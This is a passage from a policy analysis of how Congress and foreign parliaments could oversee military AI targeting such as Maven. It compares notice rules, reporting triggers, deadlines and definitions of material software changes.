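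### Detailed figures on chatbots

Other parts of the Senate's defense bill would require far more specific reports, mostly on office software. Under section 1643, the Pentagon would brief the defense committees every year through 2029 on GenAI.mil, the platform its staff use to access chatbots. The briefing would include the number of daily users, the share of sessions for each AI model, the average length of a prompt and how often people asked a follow-up question. Under section 1646, the committees would receive notice within 30 days of any change to the list of models the Pentagon plans to add to or remove from the platform.

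Congress reasonably wants these figures to judge whether the workforce is learning to use AI. The request also shows that legislators can ask for exact numbers about software without disrupting its use. Congress could ask for similar figures on Maven, such as how many targets it recommended, how many of those recommendations officers rejected, and how long officers spent on each one. Those figures would be more sensitive, but the committees already receive quarterly classified briefings on cyber operations.

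Two other sections concern AI that is manipulated or behaves in unintended ways. Section 1645 would require annual briefings through 2030 on deliberate attempts to manipulate military AI, including how well the Pentagon can monitor deployed systems in real time for manipulation, malfunction or "other unintended behavior". Section 1642 would require binding security standards for AI agents by December 2027, including procedures for detecting and containing unauthorized actions. The committees would then get a briefing on the standards and another on whether the armed forces were following them. Legislators could learn a good deal about the Pentagon's safeguards from these briefings, but neither section is aimed at ordinary targeting errors.

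### The House's approach

The House draft leaves more to the Pentagon. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it gives the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, compared with the 90 days in Trump's memorandum. The new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility and include procedures for identifying who authorizes, supervises and can stop the use of force. It would also cover "artificial intelligence-enabled systems", so it may apply to Maven more clearly than the Senate's text does. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the House failed to strengthen human control of these weapons.

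A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee also includes an "AI Incident and Vulnerability Reporting Program" for the department. The program could help Congress indirectly by creating records that a committee could demand. Its value for overseeing targeting would depend on whether "incident" covers mistaken recommendations or only security failures.

These provisions all concern the future, but Representative Yassamin Ansari sought a report on a past event, the use of AI in the strikes on Iran. A one-time report would not create a lasting system, but it would address the question that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March.

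### Objections from the Pentagon and others

Hegseth has made speed the center of his AI policy. In a strategy memo of January 9, 2026, he wrote that "speed wins" and argued that the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the chance that an AI system does not do quite what its users intend. On that view, a 15-day wait or a new layer of approval helps an enemy without such requirements.

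The argument is more persuasive against some of these proposals than others. A vote of Congress could take months, and Gillibrand's 30-day certification for homing missiles could hold up a weapon that troops need. Her 15-day notice would rarely delay anything, because it applies to a whole category of use and has an emergency exception. Replacing one company's model with another's in the middle of a war, as the Pentagon might have had to do after Trump's order against Anthropic, would not by itself trigger that notice. Waiver notices and annual reports come after the decision, so they cannot slow it down.

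The approvals and tests behind a notice take longer than the notice itself. But the military has its own reasons to test a targeting system before relying on it, and Directive 3000.09 already requires senior reviews of autonomous weapons. That leads to the opposite objection, that new laws are redundant. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* acknowledges that the directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". However, the president has just ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive, so it is a weak substitute for a law.

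A better objection is that statutes go out of date. Congress cannot easily predict what AI systems will do in three years, and a definition that fits today's software may exempt later systems or burden harmless tools. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a detailed law on autonomous weapons could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to revisit it. That would help with obsolete rules, but Section 702 of FISA shows that a surveillance law can expire before Congress agrees on a replacement, and a reporting duty that lapsed in the middle of a war might be hard to restore.

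Reports also take up the time of the people who run the programs, and committees do not always read them. The Senate's defense bill includes a section titled "Repeals of existing reporting requirements", so its drafters evidently think the Pentagon already writes some reports that nobody needs. This is a good reason to ask for fewer reports with better figures, but not to go without any on the software that helps choose targets.

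### The unfinished defense bill

The House passed its NDAA 216 to 212 on July 22 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted no because of the war on Iran. Adam Smith, the top Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said that supporting anything in defense now meant "de facto supporting this war". Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason. Kelly had already voted against the Senate bill in committee, citing its cost, even though his amendment was adopted.

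Democrats have been holding up the defense bill, the bill most likely to turn the AI proposals into law, even though Democratic senators wrote most of those proposals. House Republicans added another obstacle by arranging to attach the SAVE America Act, which would impose stricter identification rules on voters, to the defense bill before sending it to the Senate. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until the voting bill reached him, but Senate Republican leaders said they lacked the votes to pass it.

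The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources*, where the committee posts documents on the bill, lists no House-Senate compromise text. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's draft. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its November spending bill, still cites S. 4784 as the NDAA.

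If the two chambers do not finish work on these bills before the new Congress meets in January, the bills will all expire and their sponsors will have to start again. Democrats would then control the committees, but the same president could veto the result. The duties Congress has already enacted would continue, including the report on advanced AI due on January 31.

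## How parliaments outside the United States are informed

Gillibrand's bill would keep most new autonomous weapons out of use until Congress voted for them. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, already has similar power over sending troops abroad. In the Netherlands and Britain the government makes that decision, but the Dutch government has to inform parliament first, and the British government is expected to consult it.

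| Country | Before armed forces deploy | Force in law | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The Bundestag votes | Binding, and a court can review it | Immediate danger, and rescues that publicity would endanger |
| Netherlands | The government informs parliament | Binding, under Article 100 of the constitution | Compelling reasons for silence |
| Britain | The government lets the House of Commons debate | None | Emergencies, as ministers judge them |

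### Germany: a vote before troops leave

The Bundestag has voted on deployments more than 140 times since the end of the Cold War. The Federal Constitutional Court (2015) held that the Bundestag must consent to all deployments of armed forces abroad, even if they do not resemble a war. The court's earlier *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008* (2008) required consent once there is a "concrete expectation" that German soldiers will become involved in armed conflict. That case concerned Germans aboard NATO surveillance aircraft over Turkey in 2003, so people who only gather and pass on data can need a mandate from the Bundestag. But the test refers to soldiers, so a government could dispute whether it covers a drone that no soldier accompanies abroad.

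Under a 2005 law, the government's request to the Bundestag must describe the mission, area, legal basis, maximum number of troops, their capabilities, duration and cost. According to *Das Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz*, a study of the law, the Bundestag can only approve or reject the request, and the government decides operational details. Approving a bombing campaign would therefore leave the choice of targeting software to the military.

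A request for a minor deployment, such as a reconnaissance team armed only for self-defense, counts as approved unless a parliamentary group or 5% of members ask for a debate within seven days. Coons and Reed's 30-day objection clause would have worked similarly.

Section 5 of the law, as published by the Bundestag, lets the government act before a vote when danger allows no delay. The government may also rescue people without a prior vote for as long as a public debate would put their lives at risk, but it must inform the Bundestag in a suitable way before and during the mission. If an emergency deployment continues, the government must seek approval as soon as possible and withdraw the troops if the Bundestag demands it. The Federal Constitutional Court explained that approval counts "only for the future", so a refusal doesn't make the first days of the deployment illegal in retrospect.

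The government also needs no vote if the operation ends before the Bundestag could influence it. The Federal Constitutional Court decided this in a case about the evacuation of 132 people from Libya in February 2011. A raid as short as the one that captured Maduro could therefore take place without a vote in Germany too, if there was a real emergency. The government would still have to give the Bundestag a prompt and detailed account, and the court could examine whether the emergency had existed. In the United States, the president alone judges whether circumstances justify late notice of a covert action.

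Special forces missions receive much less scrutiny. By long-standing practice, the government confidentially briefs the chairs and party representatives of the defense and foreign affairs committees before it sends special forces and after important operations. Those members may inform the leaders of their parliamentary groups. This resembles notice to the Gang of Eight, except that the whole Bundestag has usually voted in public on the wider mission.

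### Hawija: a timely letter and false answers

Article 100 of the Dutch constitution requires the government to inform parliament before it deploys forces to maintain or promote the international legal order. If compelling reasons prevent this, the government must inform parliament as soon as possible afterward. The government informed parliament by letter in September 2014, before Dutch F-16s joined the campaign against Islamic State. Parliament therefore knew about the mission from the start, but it did not know what harm one of the mission's deadliest strikes had caused.

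On the night of June 2, 2015, Dutch jets struck a car bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. Munitions stored there exploded, destroying hundreds of buildings and killing at least 70 civilians. The defense minister, Jeanine Hennis, at first declined to confirm whether civilians had died. According to Dutch News' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025), a commission led by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, found that Hennis later gave parliament "incomplete and incorrect" information about the type of F-16 missions, the procedure for using weapons and the number of civilian casualties. The government informed parliament in detail only after the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC revealed the deaths in 2019.

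The commission reported in January 2025, almost ten years after the strike. In March a later defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, apologized for the years of incorrect information, according to *Dutch apologies are an important step for Hawija residents* by the Dutch peace organization PAX. At the end of that month, officials found video that a plane had recorded over the site on the morning after the attack. The commission, which had missed this important record despite having years to work, had to reopen its inquiry. According to a letter from the Dutch Ministry of Defence (2026), a second inquiry into the video helped to establish what the Dutch commander in the field had known when he wrote his report on the strike.

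Article 100 could not have prevented any of this, because it covers the decision to deploy and not the results. A minister also depends on the information that the military and its allies pass on. The commission found errors in the organization of the US-led coalition and in the Dutch government, particularly over intelligence, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025). If a Dutch pilot bombed a target that an ally's software had recommended, the minister might be unable to tell parliament how the ally had chosen it.

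### Britain: a custom and a committee

Since the Iraq war of 2003, British governments have usually let the House of Commons debate military action beforehand. No statute requires this, but the custom can still influence decisions, as when David Cameron dropped plans to attack Syria in 2013 after losing a vote. On April 14, 2018, however, Theresa May joined the United States and France in striking Syrian chemical weapons sites while Parliament was on its Easter break. Members could criticize the attack only after it was over, when she explained the decision to the Commons two days later, citing the need for speed and secrecy.

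A British drone strike in Syria on August 21, 2015 had already shown how little Parliament might learn about a secret operation. The strike killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, and two other people. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament (2017) called it the first British drone strike on a terrorist target outside a military campaign. Prime Minister David Cameron told the Commons about the strike in September 2015, according to Just Security.

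The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both houses, wanted to examine the intelligence behind the strike that killed Khan and those that killed two other British nationals, Junaid Hussain and Mohammed Emwazi. Rights and Security International's *Limited accountability* recounts that Cameron ruled out the other two strikes. The committee could examine only the threat that Khan had posed. It judged that threat to be very serious, but the government withheld papers that ministers had used in deciding to kill him. The campaign group said in *Intelligence and security committee ‘profoundly’ disappointed with government’s lack of transparency* that the missing documents had hindered the inquiry. The committee could assess the intelligence on Khan, but not how ministers had weighed it against the alternatives.

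The UK government had promised to respond in substance to the committee's reports within 60 days. Defty (2019) pointed out in *When will the government respond to the Intelligence and Security Committee's report* that two years later it had still not replied in detail to this one. Parliament's human rights committee asked for the policy on lethal force outside armed conflict, but the government refused to clarify it, calling the question "hypothetical", according to Just Security's *UK Government's Response on Drone Strikes Policy Leaves British Parliament Wanting More*.

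### Overseers who search the systems themselves

Norway and the Netherlands have independent bodies that can search intelligence agencies' computer systems instead of relying on what officials choose to report. Norway's parliament, the Storting, elects the seven members of the EOS Committee, named after the Norwegian initials for intelligence, surveillance and security. Members can't be sitting legislators or have worked for the agencies. According to the committee's *Annual report for 2025* (2026), it can search the agencies' systems directly, without telling them what it is looking for. The committee carried out 18 inspections in 2025. It also has access cards to the foreign intelligence service's premises and a room there with its own workstations.

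That service may store metadata, such as the sender and time of a message, in bulk from cables that cross Norway's border, but it may store content only for specific targets that a court has approved. In December 2024 the EOS Committee asked how the system kept the two apart. In January 2025 the service switched off a module that had been storing the subject lines of emails, which count as content. An internal review found two more such modules in April, but storage did not stop completely until about the start of September. The service then deleted the data without measuring how many subject lines it had kept, so nobody can establish the scale of the violation. The committee's *Special Report on unlawful data storage* (2025) reached the Storting that November.

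The head of the service replied that its own controls had found the fault and that analysts had never used the subject lines. His reply had some merit, although the committee had asked its question just before the first module was shut down. Direct access let the committee follow the repairs almost as they happened and judge that they were too slow. The committee also traced part of the problem to purchased software that did not fit Norwegian law. Internet standards treat a subject line as information that accompanies a message, while the law protects it as content. The FBI's uncounted searches also resulted from how its software worked.

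The CTIVD, which oversees the two Dutch intelligence services, has direct access to all relevant systems and can question staff under oath, according to its *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). In June 2026 it reported that groups of staff at the services had unlawful access to personal data and that the services had repeatedly kept large quantities too long, according to Security Management's *Inlichtingendiensten verbeteren waarborgen bij gebruik bulkdata*. Interior minister Heerma (2026) and the defense minister told the House of Representatives in August that the services had already identified several of the risks and reported incidents to the CTIVD. They also said they expected to tell the House about such incidents only in public annual reports or through "the appropriate channels".

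In both countries, the agencies found many of the faults themselves. The overseers contributed mainly by verifying these faults and reporting them to parliament in detail the agencies might not have provided. The CTIVD publishes what it can and sends secret findings to the ministers and the House's intelligence committee, so some legislators can read them.

Despite its direct access, Norway's EOS Committee cannot see "particularly sensitive information", which includes the names of sources and some operations abroad, and it cannot order an agency to do anything. The police security service kept collecting airline passengers' data after the committee criticized it in 2014, according to the committee's *Special report to the Storting on PST's unlawful collection and storage*. Secrecy can also delay legislators' access to a finding. After Russia jailed Frode Berg, a Norwegian who had worked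 for the intelligence service, the Storting had to demand the committee's report on the case before some of its members could read it, NewsInEnglish.no reported.

A more serious limit on their oversight of AI targeting is that both bodies judge whether intelligence agencies obey the law, not whether their methods work. They might discover that a system used data unlawfully, but they would not normally measure how often it recommended the wrong building. An air force's targeting software might also fall outside their remit.

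### What these parliaments hear about AI

None of the four countries appears to have a law requiring that parliament be told when the armed forces start using AI to help choose targets. What legislators learn depends largely on the questions they ask and on the overseers' priorities.

The Dutch parliament received an explanation of the Ministry of Defence's policy on AI decision-support systems only after a newspaper story. On June 2, 2026, a member asked about a report that Palantir, the company behind Maven, could access secret defense data, according to an internal note from the ministry. The ministry promised to explain the policy, which it had recently introduced, and did so on June 29 in its *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026). The reply was quick, but the policy was already in place. The House had discussed military AI in January, in a debate whose agenda included a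 letter on international efforts to promote its responsible use (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2026).

The CTIVD announced in September 2025 that it would survey how the two intelligence services use AI and automated data analysis. It will then decide whether to investigate if those uses are lawful. Under a temporary law, a separate review board no longer has to approve automated analysis of one type of bulk data in advance, according to the Rathenau Instituut's *Veiligheid en grondrechten in balans* (2026), and this law is the blueprint for a permanent one.

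Norway's EOS Committee paid particular attention to the foreign intelligence service's use of AI in 2025 and devoted its annual conference to the subject, but its published chapter on the service contains no findings about AI. When the German government asks parliament for a mandate to deploy forces, it must list their capabilities. The list could include targeting software, but the law does not require that detail. The defense ministry must also submit contracts worth more than €25 million to the Bundestag's budget committee, so members can ask about an expensive AI system before the military buys it.

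Outside the United States, Britain's Parliament has examined the subject most thoroughly in public. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, with 36 conclusions and recommendations on AI in weapons. The committee wanted Parliament to have a larger role in decisions on autonomous weapons, according to the UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI* (2023). The government answered in February 2024 that the advice to be cautious "mirrors" its own approach. *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), by Drone Wars UK, a group critical of armed drones, found that the response mostly restated existing policy. In a debate that April, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), the defense minister in the Lords again agreed that caution was wise. The committee that wrote the report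 has no current inquiry.

### What would not transfer to the United States

A prime minister or chancellor normally needs a majority in parliament to stay in office, which is why a custom with no legal force could stop Cameron in 2013. A US president keeps the job after losing a vote, and the White House could dismiss the Iran resolution that both chambers adopted in June 2026. An American version of the British custom would therefore be very weak.

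Parliamentary questions also depend on that system. Dutch ministers have to answer members in the chamber, and one member's question led to the letter on AI within a month. US cabinet secretaries do not sit in Congress, and when senators asked for a prompt account of the Minab strike, the Pentagon replied only that its investigation was ongoing.

Ministers and members of the governing parties depend on each other, so the members often protect ministers they could remove. The Bundestag has almost always approved the military deployments the government has put to it. In the United States, the president's opponents can control Congress, and they have more reason to look for mistakes.

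Congress could write Germany's consent rule into US law, as Gillibrand proposes for autonomous weapons and as it tried to do for wars with the 60-day limit. The rule would be harder to enforce than in Germany, where the Bundestag and its parliamentary groups can take the government to the constitutional court. US courts have generally refused to decide lawsuits by members of Congress over the use of force.

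Direct inspection depends least on the form of government. Norway's overseers are not legislators and can only criticize, so Congress could create a similar body without giving it executive power. A president would probably object to it searching operational files, and even Norway closes some of those files to its overseers.

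## Which uses of AI should trigger a report, and when

A law that requires the armed forces to tell legislators about AI targeting must specify what triggers a report. Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, argues that a statute would first need to define which AI tools it covers. Older reporting laws are only a partial guide. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, points out that they presume separate, identifiable actions, while an AI system that supports battlefield command may run continuously in the background.

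A legislature can choose among three kinds of trigger:

- A *system trigger* applies when an agency first fields a named tool or a category of tools.
- An *event trigger* applies when something happens, such as a strike, a search or a failure.
- A *threshold trigger* applies when the use of AI passes a set amount, for instance when software nominates more than 500 targets in one operation, or more than half of them.

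### Five test cases

The differences are easiest to see with concrete uses of AI:

1. Software flags vehicles in drone video, and analysts decide what to do about them. In Maven, a yellow box appears around each possible target, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*
2. A language model takes a list of targets that officers have compiled and ranks them by importance.
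3. A munition flies to an area and attacks whatever matches a stored description, without an operator choosing the target.
4. An AI agent searches location and purchase records that a defense agency has bought, looking for US residents who fit a profile.
5. A logistics planner schedules deliveries of fuel, food and spare parts.

Suppose the military hits 12,000 targets in a four-week campaign. Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* gives a Central Command total of more than 12,000 for Iran, so this figure is realistic. Suppose also that the flagging software and the ranking model contribute to every strike, the military fires another 50 self-targeting munitions, and the agent checks on 100 residents every hour.

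| Case | Notices if each new tool triggers one | Notices if each strike or search triggers one | Notices if AI nominates over 500 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle-flagging software | 1 | 12,000 | 1, if a flag counts as a nomination |
| Target-ranking model | 1 | The same 12,000 | 0 |
| Self-targeting munition | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| Agent searching purchased data | 1 | 67,200 | 0 |
| Logistics planner | 1 | 0 | 0 |

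The system trigger catches every case, and it is the only one of the three that can reliably inform legislators before anything goes wrong. But the notice would be the same whether the military used the ranking model for three strikes or for 12,000. A trigger that covered every AI tool would also bury the four important notices among hundreds about programs like the logistics planner.

Requiring a notice for every strike or search would produce 79,250 notices in four weeks, or about 2,800 a day. About 85% would concern routine searches by a single agent, which would make the important ones hard to find.

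An event trigger works much better if it covers only failures and serious harm. It then catches all five cases, including a logistics planner that leaves a unit without fuel. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate's draft defense bill would create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The Pentagon could draw on it for notices. But software that works as designed on bad data has not clearly failed. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), the Minab strike suggests that Maven let officers pick targets faster than they could check the data. The Pentagon could classify that as human error. A better trigger would be a strike that apparently kills civilians or hits a protected site such as a school, if AI helped select, rank or assess the target. Congress would then be told even if nobody had established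 that the software was to blame.

The threshold trigger is the worst of the three. It misses the ranking model because officers nominated the targets, even though the model may determine which ones the military bombs first. It misses the munition, which operates with the least human control of the five, because 50 is a small number. It doesn't cover the surveillance agent unless the law also limits the number of searches or of people searched for. Its one strength is that it reveals growth in use. If the military goes from using a tool for five targets a week to using it for 1,000 a day, legislators should know, and neither of the other triggers would necessarily require a report.

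### How officials could avoid each trigger

Presidents have avoided the 60-day limit on hostilities by defining "hostilities" narrowly, and a law on AI targeting could be avoided the same way. Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets, according to Defense One, so a duty to report targets that AI "selects" might never apply to Maven. "Nominates" is only a little better, because an analyst who clicks on a flagged truck can count as the person who nominated it. Accounts already differ on whether Claude suggested targets in Iran. The Decoder reported that it suggested about 1,000, while Defense One describes it as an add-on that coordinates other parts of Maven and does not recommend targets directly. If the law used a narrow definition, Pentagon lawyers would choose the second description to avoid reporting.

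Directive 3000.09 has the same weakness, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*. It covers only one of the five cases, the munition.

A government can easily stay under a reporting threshold by splitting a campaign into many events, as the Reagan administration did in the Persian Gulf. The 12,000 targets in the example average 429 a day. If the military kept to that pace and treated each day's orders as a separate operation, no operation would exceed 500 targets. If the threshold is instead a share of targets, planners can lower the AI-assisted share by adding targets from lists that people compiled before the war. Counting all AI-assisted targets against the same enemy over any 30 days would avoid both problems.

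Agencies can also move work outside a law's scope. Gillibrand's bill covers only the Defense Department, so it would not apply if the CIA ran the ranking model or the FBI ran the agent that searches purchased data. An agency could even stop doing its own searches and buy a finished list of names from a contractor.

Responsibility for an AI system can change often, as it has for Maven. The project began under the Pentagon's intelligence undersecretary, and in 2022 the Biden administration divided it between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Chief Digital and AI Office. On March 9, 2026, early in the Iran war, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered oversight of the Maven Smart System to move entirely to the Chief Digital and AI Office within 30 days, CSIS reports. There is no sign that Feinberg meant to avoid Congress. Gillibrand's bill would have covered the system throughout,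 because all of these offices are inside the Defense Department, but a law that applied only to intelligence agencies would have stopped covering it. The safest rule is to make any agency that uses a system's output responsible for the notice, whoever owns the software.

### One notice for a whole category

The fourth evasion requires no inventive legal interpretation, because Gillibrand's bill requires notice only before the first deployment of a *category* of high-consequence AI. Under the U.S. Senate text, the vehicle-flagging software and the ranking model both belong to the category of AI that supports lethal targeting, so whichever was deployed second would not require notice.

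Suppose the bill becomes law and the Pentagon notifies the armed services committees about this category when it deploys the flagging software on a small counterterrorism mission. A year later, a war begins. The military uses the same software on 12,000 targets, adds the ranking model, and replaces that model twice during the fighting. This clause requires no notice of any of these steps, because the category is no longer new.

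The bill would cover the munition better, because it requires a separate certification or a vote of Congress for each autonomous weapon. The surveillance agent would trigger one notice if it was the first AI tool of its kind, and later agents would trigger none. The secretary could define narrower categories, but the bill doesn't require it. The committees would still receive an annual briefing on how the Pentagon was carrying out the section, but it wouldn't have to cover any particular campaign.

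This is easy to fix by tying the notice to the written approval that the same section already requires. A senior official must approve each high-consequence *application* before the military deploys it, so the ranking model and the flagging software each get their own dated approval, and Congress would hear about both. The bill would also need to say that a new task makes a new application. Otherwise, the Pentagon could call all of Maven one application, and the problem would remain.

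### When the report is due

Just Security's *The Double Black Box* lists existing models that Congress could borrow for AI, including the 48-hour and six-month reports under the War Powers Resolution and the annual reports on surveillance. These deadlines suit different purposes, and a law on AI needs more than one.

| Deadline | What would trigger the report | Which of the five cases |
|---|---|---|
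| 15 days before first use | A new tool that influences the choice of targets, attacks on its own, or searches data on residents | All except the logistics planner |
| Within 48 hours | Apparent serious harm, or an emergency deployment | Any of them |
| Every quarter | The end of the quarter | All except the logistics planner |
| 15 days before the change | A material change to a tool or its use | Any of them, if the change gives it one of the functions above |

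Notice before first use matters most for an AI agent that recommends people for prosecution. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) describes one that combines purchased data, camera footage and government records such as mortgage applications to find possible crimes. A government could use it against its opponents and leave its allies alone, and the victims would have trouble proving that in court. O'Keefe wants Congress to approve each such deployment by law, which goes much further than notice.

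The law also has to specify when use begins. O'Keefe would let agencies test and develop systems freely but warns that they could abuse this freedom to get around the approval requirement. The risk is real because Hegseth's January strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) calls for "continuous field experimentation" that puts AI in operators' hands. Officials could describe a tool's first month in a war as an experiment, but a tool that helps choose a real target is in operational use. Gillibrand's bill handles this well by exempting only tests in a "controlled environment".

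For harm, the 48 hours should run from the first credible report, not from the end of an investigation. The Pentagon took more than a year to publicly acknowledge the 153 deaths in Yemen. After Minab, the committees could have learned from a short notice in early March that the strike had happened and whether AI had handled the target, before more than 120 House Democrats had to ask. Early notices will sometimes be wrong. A large war could produce hundreds of notices, but far fewer than if every strike required one.

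The strikes and searches themselves belong in quarterly reports, which can reveal a gradual increase that no single event would expose. The Pentagon will be collecting some of the numbers anyway, because the Department of War memo orders the Chief Digital and AI Office to measure how much staff use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. The memo also requires monthly figures on how fast the department's leading AI projects deploy their tools. Those measures are meant to speed up adoption, so they may not include mistakes, but a system for counting would already be in place.

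### What counts as a material change

A notice given before first use goes out of date quickly. Under the January memo, the goal is to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of public release, and program managers must make components replaceable "at commercial velocity". According to CSIS, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have recently agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. If each company released a model every two months and the Pentagon installed every model in four tools, it would make 72 updates a year. Committee staff would learn to ignore the notices if every update were reported.

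Gillibrand's bill lists some relevant changes, but only for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Each certification would have to describe any "substantial modification" since the last one to a weapon's algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures. Because the list includes algorithms, it could cover almost any software update, and the bill doesn't clearly say whether a modification by itself requires a new certification. Deeks proposes that Congress hear about significant changes in how an agency *uses* a high-risk tool. This is more useful, because putting an existing tool to a new use matters more than updating it to do the same job equally well.

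A workable definition would therefore depend on what the system does and how well it does it, not on its version number. A change would be material if it did any of the following:

- gave the system a new task, such as ranking targets when it had only flagged vehicles
- extended it to a new kind of target, a new group of people, or a region or type of terrain outside its tests
- removed a human check, or let the system take a step that had needed approval
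- connected it to a new type of data about people or targets
- increased its use to at least ten times the level last reported to Congress
- changed more than 5% of its answers on a fixed set of past cases, or raised its error rate on them by more than a set margin

Under the last item, which covers frequent updates, the Pentagon would keep, say, 1,000 old cases with known answers and run each new model on them before installing it. If the model's results differed from those of the version last described to Congress in more than 50 cases, the committees would get a notice. Otherwise, the update would go into the next quarterly report. If each model were compared only with the one it replaced, ten updates that each changed 4% of the answers could alter up to 40% of them without a notice.

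The 5% limit is a starting point, and Congress might want a lower one for a munition, because no analyst is there to correct it. The test also would not reveal every problem. If the stored cases contain the same outdated maps as the live database, a model can pass and still recommend a school as a target.

The other items cover changes that a software test would miss. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would perform poorly on images of Russia or Germany. Moving vehicle-flagging software from Houston to either country is a material change even if the code stays the same. Logistics software built to protect US supply lines could also be used to find the bridges whose loss would hurt an enemy most. Once officers used it that way, it would be a targeting tool and would need its first notice.

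Maven has already changed enough to meet this definition. It started with image recognition and later gained language models, which can interpret thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. In a passage from Katrina Manson's book quoted by CSIS, an unnamed official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that these models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. These figures may be too high, since they come from someone involved with the program, but the new tasks alone would require a notice. The Brennan Center says the Pentagon is also reportedly using AI in Iran to evaluate whether strikes are legal. That use would require a notice if it replaced part of a lawyer's review.

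Routine maintenance would stay outside the definition. O'Keefe would let agencies fix faults, improve the interface and strengthen security without returning to Congress, but would prohibit a move to riskier uses. The Pentagon can apply any such rule only if its suppliers disclose their updates. Gillibrand's bill would make them report security incidents and worrying behavior, but not ordinary updates. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October bill that would have the defense secretary create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors. A duty to disclose updates would fit among those requirements.

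### Is AI too widespread to define?

A law that requires reports on "the use of AI" would cover nearly everything the military does once AI is in its email, maps and spreadsheets. In his memo, Hegseth aims to give AI models to all three million of the Pentagon's civilian and military staff. CSIS estimates that the Maven Smart System alone has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from 20,000 in May 2025.

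A reporting law should define its trigger by what a system does, whatever technology it uses. The House's draft defense bill takes this approach in its new Pentagon policy, which, as quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, covers AI systems intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions on the use of force. "Support" is too broad for a reporting trigger, since it would include a program that checks the spelling of a strike order. "Recommend or materially influence" is about right. The test would be whether a different output could change what the military attacks, when, or with which weapon. A second clause would cover software that searches or analyzes data on people in the United States. Together, the two clauses would include the first four cases and exclude the logistics planner.

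Some lawmakers might prefer to base reporting on risk. Deeks suggests covering tools that pose a significant risk to life, or whose exposure could seriously damage foreign relations. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) also sorted AI uses by risk, into prohibited and "high-impact" ones. This is good evidence that the government thought it could draw such lines across its security agencies. But a risk test has the same weakness as the cyber notices, because it depends on an estimate by the agency that wants to use the tool. It is simpler to determine whether a program ranks targets, and the agency has less room to be optimistic in its answer.

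A functional definition would also cover older defensive systems, many of which run on fixed rules instead of machine learning. The Phalanx gun, the Aegis combat system and the Patriot missile system, for example, have been able to attack incoming threats without a person approving each shot for decades. Congress could list these older defenses in the law and exempt them until they change materially. Some borderline cases would remain, such as a weather model that affects the timing of a raid, but an occasional unnecessary notice would do little harm.

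### Does notice cost time in an emergency?

A 15-day wait can fit within the 30-day goal for installing new models. The Pentagon could send its notice on the fifteenth day after a model's release and finish its technical work while the committees read it. That work would take time even without a wait. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said replacing Anthropic's models was hard because adding others to classified networks takes "a lot of work", according to CSIS. Most updates wouldn't need advance notice under the definition above.

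William Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Congress should oversee AI in targeting but might be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improves. This is a stronger objection to bans and approval votes than to notices, because after giving notice the military can use a better model as soon as the 15 days are over, without waiting for Congress to change the law.

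The Pentagon should be able to act first in an emergency and report within 48 hours, as Gillibrand's bill allows in "extraordinary circumstances". For example, a supplier might withdraw its model during a war, or an enemy might learn to fool the software that flags vehicles. In a long war, however, the Pentagon might treat every deployment as extraordinary. Klare told Responsible Statecraft that similar exceptions in other bills were strict and would require a credible explanation, but conceded that a determined Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress". One safeguard would be to end each emergency deployment after 30 days unless the committees had received the full notice.

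The duty also needs to be in a statute. Hegseth's memo created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law, so it could waive a notice rule that existed only in Pentagon policy.

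## What a report should contain and how legislators can check it

Presidents usually send war powers letters on time, but the letters often omit what Congress needs to judge the military operation. An AI reporting law could fail in the same way if it set deadlines but let the Pentagon decide what to report. Legislators need a register of the AI systems in use, regular statistics on what those systems do, and an incident report on each serious failure or case of harm.

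| Document | When it is due | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Always current, with a copy to Congress every quarter | Supplier, model version and installation date; who uses the system; its role in the decision; its data sources and their age; required human checks; test results and untested conditions |
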